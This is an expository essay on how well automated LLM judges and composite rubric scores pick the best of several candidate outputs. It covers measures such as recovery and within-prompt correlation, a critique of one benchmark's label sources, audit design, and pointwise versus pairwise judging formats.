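# How reliable automated judges and composite scores are for choosing among candidate model outputs

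## The task of choosing one output from several

A language model that samples its words with some randomness gives different answers to the same request, and some are better than others. Developers use this variation by generating several outputs, scoring each with an automated judge and using the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N, where N is the number of outputs. It requires more computation per request but no retraining of the model, and it helps only to the extent that the judge can tell which output is best.

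Take a small software repair. A web form crashes when a user leaves the date field empty, and a developer asks a coding assistant to fix it. The assistant makes four independent attempts. Patch A stores a blank date. Patch B does the same but rewrites much of the date-handling code along the way. Patch C fills in today's date. Patch D catches every error the form can raise and carries on silently. A second language model then reads the request and each patch and gives marks out of ten for correctness, for keeping the change small and for readability, which the developer has weighted 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The marks here are invented:

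| Patch | Correctness | Small change | Readability | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.0 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.8 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.4 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5.6 |

Patch C wins, and the system merges it into the codebase. The patch fixes the crash, but the form now records a false date for everyone who leaves the field blank. The judge's correctness score of 8 does not reflect this fault.

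### The parts of a selection step

Each of the four patches is a candidate, meaning one of several outputs for the same request from which the system will choose. The judge is the automated scorer. In *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of language models as judges, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write judging as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where C₁ to Cₙ are the candidates and R is the result. The judge may evaluate one candidate at a time, a pair or a longer list, and R may be a score for each, a ranking or the chosen candidate.

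*JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying the abilities of judges, distinguishes two common kinds of judge. A prompted judge is a general language model with evaluation instructions in its prompt. Its owner can adapt it to a new task by rewriting those instructions, and it can give reasons, but its verdicts may change with the wording, the order of the candidates and the randomness of sampling. Developers train a reward model on human or machine preferences to give each output a single number. It usually offers no explanation, and its training data fix its criteria.

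The three criteria in the repair example form a rubric, a written list of what to look for, often with weights. The weighted score is a composite score, a single number made from several. Li and colleagues note that averaging the marks for separate aspects is a common way to produce such a score. Another way is to give the judge the separate marks and ask for an overall verdict. The weighting decided the outcome in the example, where patch B had the highest mark for correctness but finished third.

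Testing a judge's reliability requires comparing its scores with a reference label, such as an answer key, an expert's rating or a stronger model's verdict. Papers often call this label the "oracle", which overstates its accuracy. Expert ratings, for instance, are noisy too. In this literature, "true quality" generally means quality according to whichever label the researchers had.

### What the judge contributes

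Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives a small example of what depends on the judge. Four candidates for one request have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first and delivers 0.90. Now suppose the judge gives all four the same score. The system breaks the tie at random, and the expected quality is the plain average:

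(0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4 = 0.7425, or about 0.74.

A random draw from these four has the same expected quality, so the judge has added nothing. The most a judge can add on this request is 0.16, the difference between the random draw's expected quality of 0.74 and the best candidate's 0.90. Landesberg uses "recovery" for the share of that gain a judge achieves, averaged over many requests, and "top-1 accuracy" for how often it picks the best candidate.

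Only the candidate a judge ranks first affects the result. If the judge puts the 0.90 candidate on top, its choice is perfect however it orders the other three. If its only mistake is to rank the 0.70 candidate just ahead of the 0.90 one, it orders five of the six possible pairs correctly but selects an output worth 0.70, which is worse than the average from drawing at random. The benefit of using a judge also depends on how much the candidates differ. Had the best of the four been worth 0.70 instead of 0.90, a perfect choice would have gained less than 0.01 over chance, too little to justify using any judge.

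### Three uses of a judge's scores

People use the same scores to compare whole models, to choose among outputs for one request, and to certify that an output is good enough to use. Evidence that a judge does one of these well is only weak evidence that it does the others well.

To compare two models, a developer runs both on several thousand requests and averages the judge's scores for each. Averaging cancels most of the random error. If the score of a single answer is typically off by 0.2 and the errors are independent, the average over 5,000 answers is off by only about 0.003. Averaging does not remove consistent bias, such as scoring one model's style too high. So the developer needs evidence that the judge's averages track the averages of the reference labels and that its errors do not favour one of the models.

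When choosing among outputs for one request, there is no averaging over thousands of requests to shrink the judge's errors, and an error of 0.2 is as large as the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up in Landesberg's example. But if the judge scores every candidate for a request ten points too high, the winner stays the same. The relevant evidence comes from sets of candidates for the same request, with reference labels, that are about as close in quality as those the system will choose among. Landesberg accepts overall agreement with reference labels as a reasonable measure for comparing models, but denies that it validates choices within a request.

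Certification compares a score with a fixed threshold, so the ten surplus points do harm by lifting bad candidates over it. To certify outputs, one needs to know what share of those that pass are acceptable according to the reference label, and how many acceptable ones fail. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system with a language-model judge of relevance, warns that agreement with labels does not calibrate a numeric score or a new threshold. It treats the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold as one instrument that must be validated as a whole. A team that switches to a newer judge model and keeps the old threshold therefore no longer has evidence for that threshold, even if the newer model is better.

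Systems go from choosing an output to certifying it without anyone deciding that they should. In the repair example, the system used the scores to pick patch C out of four. It then merged the patch, which meant using the same scores to certify that the patch was acceptable.

### Why the best of a bad set can still be bad

A judge given four wrong patches will still rank one of them first. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call such a winner the "least bad" option. With many reward models, a developer cannot detect these cases by checking how high the winning score is, because of how the models learn.

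Their training data usually consist of pairs of responses to the same request, with a record of which one a person preferred. The standard model of such choices, known as Bradley–Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)),

where r_a and r_b are the two rewards. Only the difference appears. Rewards of 5 and 3 imply that people prefer the first response about 88 percent of the time, and rewards of −5 and −7 imply exactly the same, so the training data cannot favour one pair of numbers over the other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, state the general form. Take a reward r(x, y) for response y to request x, and add any amount c(x) that depends on the request alone. Every comparison within a request, and every best-of-N choice, comes out as before. A reward of 5 therefore has no fixed meaning such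 as "acceptable", and a 5 on one request need not indicate a better answer than a 3 on another.

Rho and Lee propose to supply the missing zero point by changing what the labellers may do. Besides choosing among the responses, a labeller can reject all of them, which economists who model choices call taking the outside option. The reward then becomes

R(x, y) = log P(labeller chooses y) − log P(labeller rejects all).

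A positive R means that labellers are more likely to choose the response than to reject every option, and a negative R means the reverse. The standard rightly varies with the request, since people tolerate small errors in a poem that they would not tolerate in an answer to a factual question. If even the highest-scoring response has a negative R, the system can withhold it and pass the request to a person, a step known as escalation. The method does not change the ranking of responses within a request. However, it recovers the labellers' standard of acceptability, and labellers who skim a patch may well accept one that writes false dates.

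A rubric can tell a prompted judge that 7 out of 10 means "fit to merge", but only a test against reference labels can establish whether patches that score 7 are fit to merge. Judges that compare candidates in pairs don't use an absolute scale. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of automated bug-fixing, counts this as their advantage, because scoring candidates one at a time requires a judge calibrated on an absolute scale. That requirement seems too strong for picking a winner, since separate scores need only be consistent among the candidates for one request. Certifying that a candidate is good enough does require calibration, because winning every comparison shows only that the candidate beat the others. Even a calibrated score needs some discount when it belongs to the winner, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate quality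 (the winner's curse).

### Where developers use selection

Coding tools now offer this procedure as an ordinary feature. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can make between one and four attempts at a task, which its documentation page *Codex CLI features* calls "best-of-N runs". When OpenAI launched the feature, it left the choice to the user, according to the announcement quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. The code editor Cursor can run up to eight agents on one prompt, each in its own copy of the code, according to its *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. In version 2.2, from December 2025, Cursor added a judge that waits for all the agents to finish, picks one result and gives its reasons in a comment, though the user can ignore the recommendation.

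Other systems use the winning output, or pass it to the next stage, without anyone reading it first. WebGPT, a 2021 question-answering system that Rho and Lee cite, used a reward model to choose among its sampled answers. In mathematics, a judge can grade each candidate proof against a reference solution and a rubric, much as the judges in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) grade students' solutions. Long research reports rarely have a single reference answer, so the judge has to rely more on a rubric.

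Some systems also select among versions of their own instructions. *SePO* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites system prompts, including its own, and keeps an archive that rejects any new prompt scoring below its parent on a set of evaluation tasks. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a model rewrites the prompt for one part of a program based on where that part failed, and the replacement must be usable without further editing. Choosing a bad prompt does more damage than choosing a bad chat answer, since the prompt affects every later request. GEPA, one of the prompt optimisers that *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) reviews, keeps a set of candidates with complementary strengths instead of choosing a single winner at each step.

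### Checks that run and judges that read

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) divides methods for choosing among code patches into execution-based methods, which run the code and usually its tests, and execution-free methods, which use a model or a similarity measure to assess the patch without running it. A test provides facts only about the behavior it covers. In the repair example, all four patches pass a test that submits an empty form and checks for a crash, but patch C fails a test that reads back the stored date.

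Tests also cannot distinguish between patches that pass the same number of tests, as *SWE-RM* (2025) points out, and badly written tests, including model-generated ones, mislead. A judge that reads the patch makes finer distinctions and needs no working copy of the software, but *Agentic Rubrics* describes such judges as potentially less reliable and sometimes sensitive to style rather than function. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean provides a stricter check by verifying every step of a formal proof, but it does not check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

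Many coding systems combine tests with a model's judgment. The one in All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* uses its tests as a gate, discarding any patch that fails regardless of its score, and then submits the remaining patch that a trained critic scores highest. CodeMonkeys, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, uses model-written tests to narrow the candidates to the three that pass the most, and a further model-run stage chooses among those. *LatentSift* (2026) sets out how to assess such a combination. The selector has no access to the held-out tests that decide success, and researchers compare its success rate with the share of tasks on which at least one candidate works. No selector can exceed that share, because it cannot succeed when every candidate is wrong. Raising the share requires a better generator or more attempts.

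A program can check only a few things in a research report, such as whether its links open and its quotations match their sources. A person or an automated judge has to assess whether the argument holds up.

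## Testing whether a judge picks the better candidate

A common check on a judge is to score a few hundred outputs, collect reference labels for the same outputs and compute the correlation between the two. A high correlation does not mean that the judge can choose well among candidates, because the agreement may be about the requests. Suppose a judge scores two candidates for an easy request and two for a hard one (the numbers are invented):

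| Request | Candidate | Reference label | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The judge ranks the worse candidate first on both requests, even though the correlation over the four rows is 0.92. The correlation is high because the judge correctly scores answers to the easy request above answers to the hard one, but the system only has to choose between answers to the same request.

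### Measures of choice

Landesberg separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting every score into a request average and a deviation from it:

judge's score = judge's average for the request + s

reference label = average label for the request + o

Here s and o are specific to each candidate. The average is the same for every candidate, so only s affects the choice. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between s and o over all candidates and requests. In the table above, it is −1.

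Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't help it pick the better candidate, because any transformation that keeps higher scores higher also keeps the same winner. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges in this way, their overall correlation with the labels rose by about 23 percent on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Top-1 accuracy and recovery measure the choice itself:

top-1 accuracy = P(the candidate with the highest judge score has the highest label)

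recovery = (J − R) / (B − R)

J is the average label of the candidates the judge chose, B is the average label of the best candidate for each request, and R is the average label under random choice. Recovery is negative when the judge chooses worse than chance.

Tied scores, which leave the choice to chance, need a measure of their own. If a judge ties on a share t of pairs and orders a share p of the remaining pairs correctly, then

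tie-adjusted agreement = (1 − t) × p + t / 2.

If a judge ties on 80 percent of pairs and is right on 90 percent of the rest, its tie-adjusted agreement is only 58 percent. Reporting the 90 percent alone would hide the effect of the ties.

The overall correlation does not determine recovery. Landesberg proves that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 can occur with any recovery from 0 to 100 percent, by constructing datasets that differ in how much of the variation lies between prompts. The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide, and it equals recovery under the idealised assumptions of normally distributed noise and no ties.

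### The 5,000-request benchmark

Landesberg's main experiment uses 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to anonymous models. Each request has four candidates. Two come from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 405B. The judge scores each candidate from 0 to 100.

The correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0 percent (95 percent interval, 18.9 to 23.3). Top-1 accuracy was 31.6 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance.

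Differences between requests accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the labels and 74 percent of the variation in the judge's scores. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both candidates the same score in two thirds of the pairs. It agreed with the labels on 67.6 percent of the pairs it did separate, but tie-adjusted agreement was 55.2 percent.

The benchmark came from earlier work on comparing whole systems, where cheap judge scores did much better. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) averaged a judge's raw scores for each of five systems on these requests, and the averages ranked 90.9 percent of system pairs correctly. Calibrating the scores against a small set of labels and accounting for response length raised this to 94.4 percent.

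### Where the labels came from

Landesberg takes the reference labels as given from the earlier data release and names OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. But Landesberg and Narayan, who describe the same source of requests and the same five systems, report that GPT-5 supplied the labels and that the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a model about 16 times cheaper. The PyPI description of their software, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, and an outside reanalysis of the public sample, Sood's *From Scores to Signs* (2026), also list GPT-5 as the source of the labels and GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

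GPT-4.1-nano probably also produced the scores in the 2026 benchmark. Landesberg reports running GPT-5 at temperature 0 (the setting that minimises randomness), but Landesberg and Narayan say that setting was not available for GPT-5. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost exactly the benchmark's figures. When Landesberg ran GPT-5 as the judge on a small sample, recovery was 79.8 percent. The benchmark's 21.0 percent therefore probably reflects a small, cheap judge and is not a reliable guide to what a strong model achieves.

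No person rated these answers, so the benchmark does not measure agreement with people. Each label is a single GPT-5 score sampled at temperature 1.0, and scoring the same answer again could have given a different number. This noise lowers the within-prompt correlation more than the overall correlation, because true quality varies less among answers to the same prompt. If noise made up a tenth of the variance in the labels, a judge that scored every candidate at its true quality would have an overall correlation of 0.95 with the labels, but a within-prompt correlation of only about 0.78. Landesberg and Narayan did not score responses repeatedly, so the amount of noise is unknown. The benchmark probably understates how well the judge tracks GPT-5's average score.

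The weakness also appears when the labels are not made by a model. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems with 32 candidates each, using labels that record whether the answer is correct. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30 percent. The gap between the correlations was smaller than in the first analysis because 70 percent of the variation in correctness was between candidates for the same problem.

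### Easy candidates and better judges

The benchmark also holds a fifth response to every request, which a model wrote to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent. The judge had not improved, since it correctly ordered 98.2 percent of the pairs containing an unhelpful response but still only 67.6 percent of the others.

Sood's reanalysis contains a small example of the same effect. Excluding ties, the judge compared 26 pairs of answers to the same request and was right on 22 of them (84.6 percent). Eighteen of the 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the judge got all of those right. It got four of the other eight right, the same as chance.

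Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the requests, with the bad responses left out:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of judge matters a great deal, and the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt one for all five judges. But the table doesn't rank the models fairly. If the labels were again GPT-5's scores, GPT-5.2 had an advantage because its scores were compared with those of a closely related model. Three of every four answers that Llama 3.3 70B scored were its own. Newer models have since replaced all five.

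Landesberg suggests, based on a separate calculation, that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, where recovery is near 50 percent. The table is roughly consistent with this. I would not rely on the calculation's lower end, because it gives 25 percent recovery at a correlation of 0.17, while the main benchmark's judge recovered only 21.0 percent at a correlation of 0.27.

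### Scoring candidates in pairs

If ties cause much of the loss, asking the judge directly which of two candidates is better might recover it. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. Switching from separate scores to direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent of pairs and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. The separate scores had tied on 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. Direct comparison produced a winner for nearly all of these, and 78.5 percent of those winners were correct.

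The uncertainty about which model was the judge also affects this result. If GPT-4.1-nano produced the stored scores and GPT-5 made the new comparisons, the improvement comes from both a better question and a better judge. The 7,000 pairs also include 500 easy ones in which one response is deliberately bad, and these raise recovery for both methods.

A stricter test used best-of-4, with the same model scoring candidates separately and comparing all six pairs. The full set of comparisons did worse. On 100 requests, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2 percent with separate scores and 12.3 percent with comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. On 40 requests, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8 percent with separate scores and 68.6 percent with comparisons. When Landesberg cut the comparisons to match the number of tokens used by separate scoring, recovery rose to 14.5 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and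 73.2 percent for GPT-5, still below separate scoring.

These samples are too small to establish that comparing pairs is worse, but they show that a large gain in best-of-2 need not carry over to best-of-4. If the labels were the stored GPT-5 scores, GPT-5's high recovery shows only how far it agrees with itself.

None of these candidate sets quite matches ordinary best-of-N, where one model answers the same request several times. Landesberg ran a pilot of this setup on 24 requests. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main benchmark, but recovery was 2.2 percent and top-1 accuracy was 27.4 percent. With so few requests, the margin of error on top-1 accuracy is up to 18 points either way, which is too wide to tell a useless judge from a moderately good one. The pilot is still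 a reason to test a judge on repeated samples from one's own generator.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger check

A system could let a weak judge decide the clear cases and get a better verdict on the doubtful ones, using a small margin between the top two scores as the sign of doubt. In Landesberg's data, choosing requests this way was little better than choosing them at random. Sending the quarter of requests with the smallest margins to the reference labels gave an average quality of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for a random quarter and 0.834 for the quarter where the labels would help most.

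The expected benefit of checking a request is the probability that the judge chose wrongly multiplied by the quality lost when it does. When the gap between the top two scores was larger, the judge made slightly fewer errors, but those errors tended to lose more quality, so the expected benefit of checking stayed about the same. The gap was also of little use in a 500-request subsample, where the top two scores were equal 99 percent of the time.

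Two other signals worked better on that subsample: the width of a 95 percent confidence interval that the judge gave with each score, and the spread of five repeated scores. Each had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit of checking. Choosing a quarter of the requests by interval width captured 26 percent of the possible improvement over random selection, compared with 5 percent for the margin. The intervals were too narrow, containing the right value only 74 percent of the time, but their relative widths were still informative. On the mathematics problems the correlation fell to 0.13, so a team would have to test the signal on its own task before relying on it for escalation.

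### Designing an audit

An audit of a judge should reproduce the choice the system will make. In outline:

1. Draw requests at random from the system's real traffic and set them aside before anyone uses them to write the judge's prompt, pick a judge model or set a threshold.
2. Generate the candidates with the same model, settings and N as in deployment. Don't add bad answers to make the set more varied.
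3. Collect a reference label for every candidate from a source independent of the judge. Labellers should not see the judge's scores.
4. Run the judge exactly as the system will run it, including the rule for breaking ties.
5. Report recovery, top-1 accuracy, within-prompt correlation and the tie rate, each with an interval.

Using a different copy of the model is not enough to ensure independence. Two models from one developer may share preferences, and a judge may favour its own writing. In a code-generation test, Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o-mini's calibrated scores for its own programs were too high by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where tests or an answer key can establish correctness, they provide better labels than another model's opinion. For open-ended work, the labels should come from people who know the subject.

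People also disagree on such work, so it is fairer to compare a judge's recovery with a human expert's than with 100 percent. To measure the expert's recovery, evaluators can have two experts label the same candidates independently, choose winners using the first expert's scores, and compute recovery from the second expert's labels. A judge with 55 percent recovery against those same labels is close to a human expert if the first expert reaches 60 percent, but poor if the first expert reaches 90. Chance-corrected agreement serves a similar purpose for verdicts such as pass or fail.

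### How many requests to label

Top-1 accuracy gives one result per request, right or wrong. For a rate p, the number of requests needed for a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 5 points is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05².

The required sample is largest at p = 0.5, where this gives 384.2, rounded up to 385 requests. With four candidates each, that means 1,540 labels. The four candidates are not independent observations because they share a request, so anyone computing intervals by resampling should resample whole requests.

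With 385 requests, a top-1 accuracy of 31.6 percent has a confidence interval of about 27 to 36 percent, which excludes the 25 percent expected by chance. With 100 requests, the interval would be about 22 to 41 percent, and a team could not conclude from the audit that the judge does better than random selection. A team that wants this precision separately for code, mathematics and reports needs about 385 requests of each kind.

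Estimating recovery takes more labels because recovery depends on the size of each mistake as well as the number of mistakes. Landesberg's estimate from 492 labelled requests had an interval of 17.3 to 29.1 percent, or about 6 points either way. With 1,287 requests, the interval was about 4 points either way. An interval of 5 points either way would therefore take roughly 700 to 850 labelled requests on similar data.

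Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system for checking whether a judge's calibrated average is still right for that system. That is too few to measure, with this precision, how well a judge chooses among candidates for the same request.

### Tests with identical candidates

An audit can also include pairs whose correct answer is known without labels. If the judge is given the same text twice and allowed to declare a tie, any preference it reports is false. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) names such preferences after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness. A false preference between duplicates does no harm, since both are equally good, but it is evidence that the judge can pick a winner when there is no difference.

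The main experiment used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. For each item, the judge compared two copies of the preferred answer in one test, and compared the preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length in another. The researchers used two open-weight models as judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, each with a neutral prompt and with a strict one that asked for a tie unless one answer was materially better.

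Each of the four combinations produced no false preferences in 102 attempts, but the true error rates may still be above zero. If a combination's true rate were q, the probability of seeing no errors in 102 independent attempts would be (1 − q)^102, which falls to 5 percent when q is 2.9 percent. The data therefore support a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 2.9 percent for each combination.

A judge that always declared a tie would get the same perfect result, so Usami and colleagues also required it to find the preferred answer in the unequal pairs. Qwen2.5-32B did so 82.4 percent of the time with the neutral prompt. With the strict prompt, this fell to 58.8 percent, mostly because the model declared 67 ties in 204 comparisons, up from one. Both models passed the researchers' threshold for usefulness with the neutral prompt and missed it with the strict one, though Qwen3.6-35B missed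 it only narrowly.

With the neutral prompt, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b picked the better candidate in 89.2 percent of the unequal pairs, but it stated a preference between duplicates in 2 of 102 attempts. The upper limit on the true rate of these errors was therefore 6.0 percent, above the 5 percent that the researchers allowed, although the true rate may well be lower.

Duplicates can also expose faults in the surrounding software. Llama 3.1 8B correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, but chose a winner in all 80 comparisons of two empty or blank answers. Pooling the results gives a false-preference rate of 67 percent, which is not a useful measure of how the model treats real answers. A system can avoid the problem by rejecting blank candidates before the judge sees them. In another run, Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting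 the software could not accept, and Usami and colleagues declined to certify the model.

A judge can pass both tests on average and still have a serious weakness on one kind of request. On 485 further items, a Qwen3.5-35B judge had no false preferences and, with the strict prompt, agreed with the benchmark's preferred answer in 79.7 percent of comparisons. For requests that required following precise instructions, agreement was 37.7 percent. The benchmark's preferred answers are not validated human judgments, and ties counted as failures, so some of the verdicts counted as failures may be defensible. Even so, a team selecting answers to that kind of request would learn almost nothing from the overall figure.

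## Ways of asking a judge for scores

The same model can be a good or a poor judge depending on how it is prompted. It may be shown one candidate or several, and asked for a yes or no, a score or a ranking, with or without reasons. These choices affect how often the judge gives ties or makes mistakes, and they largely determine how much computation the selection step takes.

### One candidate, two or the whole set

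A judge can score each candidate alone (pointwise judging), compare two at a time (pairwise) or rank the whole set in one prompt (listwise). Sorting pointwise scores gives a ranking. Pairwise verdicts need a further rule to pick a winner, such as counting wins after comparing every pair (a round-robin) or eliminating the loser of each comparison until one candidate remains (a knockout).

| Format | Calls for N candidates | N = 4 | N = 16 |
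|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate alone | N | 4 | 16 |
| Full round-robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Whole set in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Judges tend to favour one position in the prompt, so well-designed systems run every comparison in both orders. This doubles the number of pairwise calls, to 240 for a round-robin of 16 candidates. Each pairwise prompt is shorter than a listwise prompt, though, because it contains two candidates rather than all of them.

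*PersEvalBench* (2026) also found that ties weaken separate scoring. It tested five judges on 403 pairs of responses, in which one response used what the system knew about its user appropriately and the other did not. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they scored the appropriate one higher in 63.0 percent of pairs and tied on 35.9 percent. When they compared the two responses directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0 percent of the time. The gap would be smaller in a selection system that broke ties at random, because separate scoring would then be right about 81 percent of the time.

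Direct comparison has the opposite fault, since it can produce a winner when the responses hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored each response in a pair separately, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Both models still picked winners when comparing the responses directly, and on many of the closest questions the winner changed from one run to the next. Letting the judge declare a tie reduces this problem.

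The evidence strongly favours asking a judge to compare outputs, rather than score them separately, when ranking whole systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that, with unlimited test items, a single judge's reliability could reach at most 0.986 for comparisons and 0.600 to 0.798 for separate scores. But for choosing among candidates for one request, separate scores did better in Landesberg's small best-of-4 tests.

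Listwise judging needs the fewest calls, but the judge has to consider every candidate at once. Few results compare it with pairwise judging. In *LookBack* (2026), the small vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B chose among five responses about an image. Its choices averaged 61.21 across the benchmarks with a knockout of four pairwise matches and 60.64 with all five responses in one prompt. This half-point difference comes from a small, old model, so it is weak evidence of how a current one would handle a long prompt.

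*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, reports that accuracy drops when a judge must find the one sound piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives instead of scoring it against a single alternative. Chance explains part of that drop, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. The drop was largest when the candidates were long records of an agent's steps.

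In document search, a judge that sees the candidates together can also spot redundancy among the top results, which separate scoring misses (*RLPO*, 2026). Redundancy hardly matters when the system will use only one candidate.

### Fewer comparisons and narrower questions

A knockout tournament saves judge calls, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. Suppose only one of 16 candidates is good and the judge prefers it in 85 percent of its matches. If the errors are independent, it wins all four rounds only 52 percent of the time (0.85⁴).

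Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, propose a compromise. Their method arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, then compares every candidate with the k leaders. This takes

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons, or 45 for 16 candidates and two leaders, against 120 for a round-robin. It makes no sense for four candidates, where even one leader requires seven comparisons instead of six.

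What the judge compares may matter more than how the matches are arranged. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockouts among eight candidates. Five prompted judges voted on each match, each considering one criterion, such as logical soundness, in both orders. One alternative used the same criteria but gave each candidate a separate pass or fail on each. The other kept the knockout but replaced the criteria with five votes on the general question of which solution was better. With GPT-5.2 writing the candidates and GPT-5-mini judging, the percentages of correct final choices were:

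| Method | AIME (mathematics) | HMMT (mathematics) | Humanity's Last Exam | Valid chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail by criterion | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| General comparison | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Comparison by criterion | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

Guan and Du tested pass or fail scoring, general comparison and comparison by criterion on five tasks with two generators, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparison by criterion scored highest in all ten cases, and its lead over pass or fail was statistically significant in seven. General comparison, which gives judges no specific criteria, did worse than pass or fail in nine of the ten, despite using more calls.

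The knockout was the best method but also used the most computation. With eight candidates, it takes 70 calls with two solutions each, while pass or fail takes 40 calls with one solution each. According to Guan and Du, the knockout uses up to about four times as many input tokens, and its rounds have to run one after another. They also found that changing the draw had little effect on the results, but most of their problems had several correct candidates. The draw would matter more where only one candidate is correct.

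### Scale, critique order and batching

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested three further choices on open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted rubric. Their standard protocol calls the judge once for each criterion and asks for a short critique followed by "true" or "false". They varied this protocol one element at a time, by asking for a mark from 0 to 10 instead of "true" or "false", by putting the verdict before the critique or dropping the critique, and by putting the whole rubric into a single call.

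The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B. To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. To measure stability, they repeated each judgment five times and also tried stricter and more lenient instructions. To measure usefulness, they trained two small models with the judges' scores as rewards and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the trained models on four test sets. They assessed accuracy, stability and ties in eight settings, one for each combination of judge, trained model and subject, and usefulness in 16 comparisons across the four test sets.

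| Change | Accuracy | Agreement across repeats | Tied responses | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from 0 to 10 | Up in 3 of 4 settings with the small judge, down in all 4 with the larger | Up in 7 of 8 | Fewer in all 8 | Better in 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before critique | Best of the three orders in 5 of 8 | Highest with no critique at all | No consistent change | Best or joint best in 12 of 16 |
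| Whole rubric in one call | Down in 7 of 8 | Down in 7 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 | Better in 6 of 16 |

The tie counts are the most relevant to selection because they come from sets of eight responses to the same question. A finer scale reduces ties because it allows more possible totals. Five equally weighted true-or-false criteria allow only six, while five marks from 0 to 10 allow 51. The advantage in stability is less certain. A verdict that changes from true to false counts as a complete disagreement, but a mark that moves from 7 to 6 loses only a tenth of a point, so part of the difference may come from how stability is measured.

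The order of critique and verdict can matter because a language model writes from left to right, so a critique can affect the verdict only if it comes first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that inaccurate critiques mislead weak judges. Their results fit this explanation, since putting the verdict first gave the best or joint best trained model in all eight comparisons with the small judge, but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more lenient. They recognised more satisfied criteria but also accepted more unsatisfied ones, which would be a drawback in a gate.

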